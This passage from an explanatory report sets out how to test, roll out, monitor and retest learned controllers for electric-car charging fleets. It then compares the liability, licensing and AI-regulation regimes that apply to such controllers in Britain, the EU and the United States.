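A controller running in parallel receives live data and calculates commands, but the existing controller still operates the chargers, so late readings, software crashes and forbidden commands do no harm. Running in parallel also shows how often the safeguards would have had to intervene.

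However, the cars respond only to the old controller. Suppose the old controller charges 30 cars at 7 p.m., while the new one would have waited until 1 a.m. By 1 a.m. the cars are full, so the new controller requests no power, and the 210 kW peak it would have caused never appears in the log. Testers can partly correct this by giving the new controller a simulated battery for each car that charges only on the new controller's commands. They still won't learn how drivers would react to finding a car half empty at midnight.

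### A capped share of the load

The first real release should be small enough that the grid could tolerate every charger in it doing the wrong thing at once. If the largest harmless step is $L$ and each device can change its power by $\Delta P$, the number of devices must satisfy

$$N \le \frac{L}{\Delta P}$$

This allows 1,428 ordinary 7 kW chargers for a 10 MW step, or 714 two-way chargers whose power can change by 14 kW. Each transformer also needs its own cap, so one with 45 kW to spare could take six ordinary chargers.

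Britain has already expanded one fleet service in roughly this way, from Octopus's 3 MW unit in the Balancing Mechanism to a limit of 300 MW for all such units. However, the Octopus trial didn't test a learned charging policy.

The aggregator should choose the first customers at random and keep a similar group on the old controller, as CrowdFlex did with its control groups. But if the first customers are scattered across the country, the trial can miss herding, because most streets will have only one or two cars under the new controller. That is too few to cause the night peak found in the simulations with Scottish trial data. A second group should therefore include every participating car on a few closely metered transformers, with a separate device enforcing each transformer's limit.

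During this stage, the aggregator should also switch off the new controller to test the fallback. A fallback that has never run outside the laboratory may fail when the fleet first needs it.

### How many clean trials are enough?

If a controller fails with probability $p$ in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

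$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, showing this takes about 47,000 trials in total. If engineers change the controller to fix that failure, the count should start again, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

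Benchmarks often use far fewer runs. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) tested learned controllers on tasks that include grid batteries and power station schedules, and averaged ten runs for each result. Even ten independent runs without a failure would leave a 95% upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. The test cases were also deterministic, so repeated runs give less information than ten different days would. Such a test can compare algorithms but can't show that failures are rare.

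Ten thousand homes in one demand response event are not 10,000 independent trials either. They share the same weather, software and command. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes in any two homes, $m$ homes carry roughly as much information as

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A correlation of only 0.01 reduces 10,000 homes to about 99, which puts the upper bound at 3% instead of 0.03%. For a fault that hits every home or none, $\rho$ is 1 and the whole event counts as a single trial.

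The number of cars that fail together matters as much as the failure rate. If 1 car in 10,000 fails to charge each night, a fleet of 200,000 leaves about 20 drivers short, with no noticeable effect on the grid. A fault that stops the whole fleet one night in 10,000 would occur about once in 27 years but could be serious. Confirming a rate that low from nightly operation would take 30,000 nights, or 82 years, without a fleet-wide failure. One year without a failure gives an upper bound of 0.8% a night, which is still compatible with an average of three fleet-wide failures a year.

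Simulation can quickly test a controller on many days. At 2.3 milliseconds per decision, the 600-port policy would need less than two hours of computing time to make its decisions for 30,000 days, though the simulator would need more. But the resulting bound applies only to the kinds of day that the simulator generates, so it doesn't cover faults that the simulator leaves out.

### A set of stress tests

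The worst conditions rarely occur on ordinary nights, so testers have to create them. The conditions proposed below are based on the failures described in earlier sections, and their numbers would need adjusting for each fleet.

| Stress | How to create it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecasts | Shift price and load forecasts by three hours, then replace them with last month's | Transformers stay within their ratings, and cars with known deadlines still charge |
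| Lost communication | Cut every link at the evening peak, then restore them all together | The fleet's load changes by no more than 60 MW a minute |
| Tariff change | Move the cheap period and make some prices negative, without retraining | Charging starts stay spread out, and cars reach their target charge |
| Voltage dip | Lower the voltage at real chargers by 40% for four seconds | Chargers keep running, or restart gradually without a manual reset |
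| Mass software update | Send a faulty file to a test fleet and restart it | Devices reject the file, keep the old version and restart at different times |
| Other aggregators | Add simulated fleets that follow the same price, including copies of the controller | The combined load stays within limits, and any swings die out |

Testers should also combine these stresses, because some of the 15 possible pairs have a common cause. A storm, for instance, can cause a voltage dip and break communication links at the same time. Running each test with and without the safeguards shows whether the policy is safe by itself or only because the safeguards correct it. Developers shouldn't see all the test cases in advance, or they may tune the controller to pass only those cases.

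A controller should also be tested for how it responds to small errors in its inputs. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, warn that a neural network can choose an unsafe action when its inputs change slightly. Formal verification can prove that this doesn't happen within a stated range of inputs, but someone has to write down what counts as unsafe, and the calculation becomes very hard for large networks. A weaker test that takes less computation is to vary each reading within its measurement error and look for sudden jumps in the command.

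Existing tools can do some of this. CityLearn v3 can reproduce forecast errors and lost commands, and established hardware tests cover voltage dips. Methods for testing the full range of stresses together on a realistic model are less mature. *EnergyTwin* (2025), a simulator for small local grids, proposes stress tests with equipment failures, cyberattacks and changing tariffs as future work, along with validation on real data.

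### Monitoring and retesting

A controller can start to perform worse without any change to its software, for example because customers buy different cars, a supplier changes its tariff, or a sensor drifts. The aggregator should track the controller's inputs as well as its results, including forecast errors, undercharged cars, overrides and how often a safeguard changes a command. In the Indiana house, the controller kept saving energy even as its model began to imply that sunshine cooled the house, so tracking savings alone would not have revealed the problem.

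Factories have long used a running total, called a CUSUM, to detect small but lasting changes. Let $e_n$ be the shortfall in the fleet's response on day $n$ compared with the forecast, measured in normal standard deviations. The monitor calculates

$$S_n = \max(0,\ S_{n-1} + e_n - 0.5)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_n$ exceeds 5. If the response falls short by 1.5 standard deviations every day on average, the alarm comes after about six days. A rule that waits for a single day with a shortfall of three standard deviations would take about 15. Both methods would raise a false alarm only about once every two years or less, provided that daily errors are independent and normally distributed.

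Retraining can repair a controller that has drifted, but it can also introduce new errors. A controller that always charges cars at 1 a.m. produces no new data about charging at 4 a.m., so retraining it only on its own records may not reveal that 4 a.m. has become the better choice. Charging a small, randomly chosen group of cars on a different schedule provides the missing data.

Developers can also train a policy on its past failures. Marzari and colleagues collected the situations in which a policy acted unsafely and started some later training runs from them. This improved both performance and safety on a simulated grid with six substations. Testers then need new situations for the final test, because good results on the collected ones may only mean that the policy has learned those cases.

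Every update should go through at least the simulation and stress tests again, including all cases that earlier versions failed. A new forecast model with the same inputs might then need only a short parallel run, while a new reward function or new charger firmware needs hardware tests and another capped release. Controllers that keep learning during operation are harder to approve because the version in use soon differs from the tested one. The simplest remedy is to let them learn in parallel and release the result as an ordinary update.

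The aggregator should keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails. Restoring it is also a mass software update, so the aggregator should do it in stages. If the fault is too dangerous to leave in place that long, the chargers should first switch to their tested fallback.

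## Who is responsible, and what does the law require?

Suppose an aggregator skips these tests and installs an update that starts charging all 30 cars on a street at once. The transformer fails, the street loses power for a day, and one driver misses a flight because the car's battery is empty. Several companies contributed to this, and their legal duties differ.

| Party | What it controls | Main source of responsibility in Britain |
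|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, reward and known weaknesses | Its contract with the aggregator |
| Aggregator | Commands, updates and monitoring | Its contract with the driver, negligence law and, from 2028, a licence |
| Device maker | Fallback, random delay and protection settings | Product liability and appliance rules |
| Supplier | The tariff and its cheap hours | Its contract with the customer and its supply licence |
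| Network operator | The transformer and its measurements | Its own licence, including fixed payments for long power cuts |

The driver has the simplest claim, because the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a company that sells a service to consumers to provide it with reasonable care and skill. Test records would help the aggregator show that it met this standard.

The neighbours have no contract with the aggregator, so they would have to prove negligence. English law also limits what they can recover. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors cut a factory's power cable. The Court of Appeal awarded compensation for the metal spoiled in the furnace and the profit on that batch, but not for the profit on batches the factory couldn't start. By the same logic, a neighbour could claim for spoiled food, but a shop probably couldn't claim for a day's lost sales.

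A device maker can be liable without negligence if a defective product injures someone or damages private property. British law is unclear on whether this covers software supplied without a device. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does cover software, including AI, in products sold after 9 December 2026. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

Liability for herding is harder to establish in court. If ten aggregators each charge one car at 7 kW from a transformer with 45 kW to spare, removing any one car would still leave a load of 63 kW, so each aggregator can argue that the overload would have happened anyway. Courts sometimes relax this test of causation, but the difficulty is a good reason to regulate aggregators before they cause harm.

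### Who will need a British licence

The UK government's *SSES* (2025), a consultation on licensing companies that control household loads, proposed a single licence for two activities. Carrying out either without a licence or an exemption would be an offence. The UK Government settled the definitions in August 2026:

- A **load controller** creates a load control signal, or changes one in order to alter its effect on an appliance.
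- A **flexibility service provider** has the contract with a consumer for load control at the consumer's premises.

Many aggregators will do both. The earlier draft also covered companies that only control when a signal is sent. The government removed these companies because the signals already contain their own timing.

The licence covers private electric cars and their chargers, electric heating and home batteries. Whether a company counts as a load controller depends on the kind of message it sends. Instructions, which specify what a device must do, and constraints, which limit what it may do, are load control signals. Incentives, such as prices, leave the choice to the device and are not load control signals.

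| Activity | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| An aggregator tells a charger to wait until midnight | Yes |
| An aggregator limits a device to 5 kW between 5 and 7 p.m. | Yes |
| An intermediary changes the power or times in a command | Yes |
| A supplier sends its tariff and the device makes its own schedule | No |
| A manufacturer's cloud software optimises a device solely for its owner | No, under a proposed exemption |
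| A communications company delays messages to manage traffic | No |
| A manufacturer sends an update that doesn't change how the device responds to load control | No |

The proposed exemption responds to manufacturers' concerns. Some respondents warned that companies might remove smart features if they had to follow product rules and also hold a licence. The exemption would apply to load control that benefits the consumer and isn't meant to provide services to network operators or wholesale traders. The UK Government took comments on the wording until 7 September 2026 and is also considering an exemption for small companies.

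However, a manufacturer's software that starts 200,000 cars at once would raise demand by 1.4 GW, just as an aggregator's would, whatever the company's purpose. A reinforcement-learning agent that only sets prices, like the one in Pigott's simulated neighbourhood, would also fall outside the definition of a load controller, though a supplier using one would still need its supply licence. The appliance rules partly close this gap because their random delay applies to devices that follow a tariff.

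Under these definitions, a model developer that sells a trained policy to an aggregator probably won't need a licence, since the aggregator creates the signals, but a developer that runs the policy itself and sends schedules to chargers probably will need one.

### Three application routes and an automatic grant

Ofgem's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* (2026), the regulator's decision on how to run the scheme, sets out three routes for flexibility service providers:

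| Applicant | What it can leave out |
|---|---|
| No electricity supply licence | Nothing |
| Licence to supply businesses only | Evidence on finances and management |
| Licence to supply households and businesses | Evidence on finances, management and consumer protection |

The third route is for suppliers that offer load control as part of a household tariff or an add-on to one. These suppliers will also be exempt from the matching licence conditions, because their supply licences already contain similar ones. A company without a supply licence called this an unfair advantage, and consumer groups feared gaps in protection. Ofgem replied that it had seen no evidence of harm and could withdraw the exemptions if problems appeared. No supplier is exempt from the load controller's duties on security and grid stability.

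If Ofgem doesn't decide on an application within nine months, the company receives a licence automatically. Ofgem originally rejected this rule, but companies feared that a slow decision would force them to stop operating. Ofgem now says it expects to decide in time and that the rule is there for reassurance. Still, a company could receive a licence before anyone had finished checking its security evidence. The licence conditions would still apply, and Ofgem could revoke the licence at seven days' notice if the application contained a material misstatement.

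Most other grounds for revocation require at least 30 days' notice. They include ignoring an enforcement order, leaving a penalty unpaid and failing to offer load control within a year. If the company becomes insolvent, the notice can be as short as 24 hours. The revocation schedule has no procedure for handing over the company's fleet, although cutting off a fleet's controller overnight could cause the surge described earlier. A separate condition on financial responsibility is meant to make sudden exits less likely.

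### When the duties begin

The licensing regulations were still a draft in August 2026. According to the UK government's *The Electricity Act 1989 (Load Control Licence) Regulations 2026* (2026), the consultation draft, both Houses of Parliament have to approve them before a minister can make them. The government planned to submit them in autumn 2026, so they were unlikely to become law before late in the year. If Parliament approves, the timetable is:

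- **March 2027:** Applications open. Existing companies must apply within three months to be sure of a decision or an automatic licence before the duty begins.
- **31 December 2027:** New technical requirements apply to electric heating appliances, home batteries and car chargers placed on the market.
- **March 2028:** Load controllers and flexibility service providers need a licence.
- **September 2029:** Companies licensed at the start and controlling less than 300 MW must meet their full security standard, unless Ofgem grants an extension.

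Chargers already have to follow the 2021 regulations on random delays and security. The appliance rules for 2027 were also not final in August.

### Two security regimes, divided at 300 MW

Companies that control less than 300 MW will follow the security conditions in their licence. They will assess themselves when they apply, then submit an independent review every year. Ofgem dropped plans for routine inspections after companies argued that site visits made little sense for cloud services, though it can still check sites when necessary.

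If Parliament passes the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the government expects to designate companies at or above 300 MW as operators of essential services. They would then follow the stricter Network and Information Systems Regulations instead of the licence's security conditions. Ofgem could revoke their licences for serious breaches of those regulations, but only as a last resort.

Whether a company reaches the threshold depends on how it counts its megawatts. If it adds up the ratings of its chargers, it needs about 43,000 home chargers at 7 kW, compared with about 343,000 if it counts only the one car in eight that would normally be charging on a weekday evening. Respondents complained that the method was unclear, and the government promised guidance on how the threshold will work.

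They also objected that megawatts are a poor measure of risk. Ofgem didn't address this objection and answered only that its plan follows the government's policy. Suppose five companies control 290 MW each through the same cloud provider. None of them reaches 300 MW, but one failure at the provider could affect 1,450 MW, more than the largest loss NESO currently prepares for.

### What the licence requires of the algorithm

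The British licence doesn't require regulators to approve an algorithm, and the published decisions set no separate test for learned controllers. The closest requirement is the "load control check". Before acting, a load controller must consider how its instructions could affect appliances and the electricity system, use validated data and look for irregularities. Such a check might have caught New Zealand's faulty limits.

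Companies objected that a duty to avoid "unintended or adverse consequences" was too vague, especially when they can't observe the state of the network. The UK Government replied that they need only take reasonable steps against foreseeable risks and won't be responsible for matters beyond their control. It promised guidance, but kept the condition flexible because companies are still developing their methods. Herding and old data are well-documented problems, so a company would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen them.

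The grid stability rules for load controllers are still unfinished. Load controllers will have to sign up to existing industry agreements and, through them, follow the relevant parts of the Grid Code and the Distribution Code, the technical rulebooks for the transmission and distribution networks. The government is reviewing these codes with NESO and the distribution operators. It doesn't intend to set specific requirements for load controllers itself, because it thinks the bodies that manage the codes are better placed to do so.

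Some companies didn't want to commit to rules they couldn't read yet, so the government will let them apply for a licence before joining the codes if they confirm that they intend to comply. The licence currently contains no limit on how fast a fleet may change its load, so a limit such as the 60 MW a minute in the earlier example would have to come from the codes.

Under the licence, Ofgem will ask load controllers each year how much load they control and how many devices of each type. Annual figures help with planning, but a control room can't use them to see what a fleet is doing now. Flexibility service providers must also join the Energy Ombudsman scheme, so drivers can pursue complaints without going to court.

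### When is a charging controller "high-risk" in the EU?

The EU's AI Act sets much stricter rules for uses of AI that it lists as high-risk, which include AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of the electricity supply. The 2024 text defines a safety component as a component that has a safety function, or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. A recital, which guides interpretation, describes safety components in infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people, but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function.

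A charging optimiser sold to reduce bills probably doesn't meet this test, because it is intended to save money and protects nothing. The size of a possible accident is unlikely to change this by itself, since the list covers systems *intended* as safety components. There is still an argument for including very large fleets, because a fault that moves 1.4 GW could endanger people and property.

| Software | Likely classification |
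|---|---|
| Learned policy that charges cars when electricity is cheap | Not high-risk |
| Learned forecast that helps a supplier buy electricity | Not high-risk |
| Learned guard that stops a fleet from overloading a transformer | Probably high-risk |
| Learned control of emergency disconnection | Probably high-risk |
| Fixed rule that caps charging power | Not an AI system under the Act |

These classifications are interpretations that no court has confirmed. The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines with examples, but the Commission missed the original deadline of February 2026.

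The Act therefore applies more clearly to a learned safeguard than to the learned policy that makes the safeguard necessary. This gives companies a legal reason, besides the technical ones given earlier, to enforce limits with a simple rule.

For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check its training data, keep technical records and logs, and make human oversight possible. It must also test the system's accuracy and robustness. For systems used in electricity supply, the provider normally carries out the required assessment itself. The company using the system must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

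A substantial change requires a new assessment. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. A provider could therefore define in advance how far retraining may alter a policy, but an unplanned new reward function would probably need a new assessment.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported that month. Industry had argued that it couldn't prepare without the technical standards, which were late. Systems on the market by the new date are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly.

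### The EU's demand-response code

The EU is also preparing a network code on demand response. Associations of Europe's grid operators wrote the first draft, and ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, sent a revised version to the Commission in March 2025. That version becomes binding only if the Commission adopts it, after a vote by representatives of the member states.

ACER's draft deals mainly with access to markets. It covers how aggregators qualify to offer services, how to measure what they deliver, and how distribution operators can buy flexibility to relieve local congestion. It would require transmission and distribution operators to coordinate, which could reduce conflicts between national and local needs. It doesn't set up a process for testing charging algorithms.

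### What US federal standards reach

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The standards apply to the bulk power system, meaning large power stations and the transmission grid. The law excludes facilities used in local distribution, so the standards do not cover a home charger or the transformer that serves it. States oversee most local networks, household tariffs and the rules for connecting equipment.

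A company that controls household chargers isn't automatically subject to NERC's standards, even if its fleet has as much capacity as a power station. The standards affect it mostly indirectly, through grid operators' duties to keep reserves and prepare for failures. One cybersecurity standard covers systems that can automatically disconnect 300 MW or more, the same figure as in Britain, but only as part of formal emergency disconnection schemes, which excludes ordinary charging control.

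Aggregators that enter wholesale markets must follow further rules. FERC's Order 2222, issued in 2020, requires regional market operators to admit groups of small resources and to set the minimum group size no higher than 100 kW. The operators set requirements for metering and communication, and local utilities can review whether a group would endanger their networks. These market rules do not apply to a company that only responds to retail tariffs.

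Federal guidance on AI is broader but voluntary. In December 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises infrastructure operators to understand AI's specific risks, use AI only where the benefits justify those risks, test models continuously, and keep human oversight and a way to fail safely. NERC has also published a white paper on machine learning in real-time grid operations. Neither document creates an enforceable duty for an aggregator.

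### How the three regimes compare

| | Britain, under the planned licence | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the controller | Check of foreseeable effects, with no set test for learned policies | Accuracy and robustness tests for high-risk AI | Voluntary federal guidance, plus market and state rules |
| Reporting incidents | Security incidents, and a general duty to be open with Ofgem | Serious incidents with high-risk AI, and major cyber incidents | Cyber incidents and large losses of load, mainly by bulk-system companies |
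| Common-mode failure | Random delays, with grid code requirements still to come | Backup and fail-safe measures for individual high-risk systems | Grid operators prepare for specified failures of lines and power stations |

The EU has the most detailed rules on testing, but they probably don't cover ordinary charging optimisers. Britain's licence will cover more of the companies that operate this software, but with fewer requirements about how it works. American rules depend heavily on where a device is connected and whether its aggregator sells into a wholesale market.

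Incident reporting has a similar gap in the EU, Britain and North America. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, or within two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. EU cybersecurity law separately requires medium-sized and large aggregators to give an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. Under Britain's existing rules, operators of essential services have up to 72 hours to report. NERC's standards require grid companies to report losses of a few hundred megawatts of load, normally within a day.

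A learned policy can overload a transformer without an attack, a software fault or a large loss of load. In Britain, the aggregator's general duty to be open might require it to tell Ofgem. In the EU, the AI Act's reporting rule would apply only if the policy was high-risk. In the United States, the local utility and the state would deal with the event.

Common-mode failure is the largest gap, because all three regimes mostly regulate one company or one system at a time, even when companies share software. Ofgem's planned annual questions cover load and device types, which could reveal whether one charger model is very common. To find shared software, Ofgem would also have to ask each company who supplies its forecasts, hosting and control policy, then add up the megawatts that depend on each supplier.
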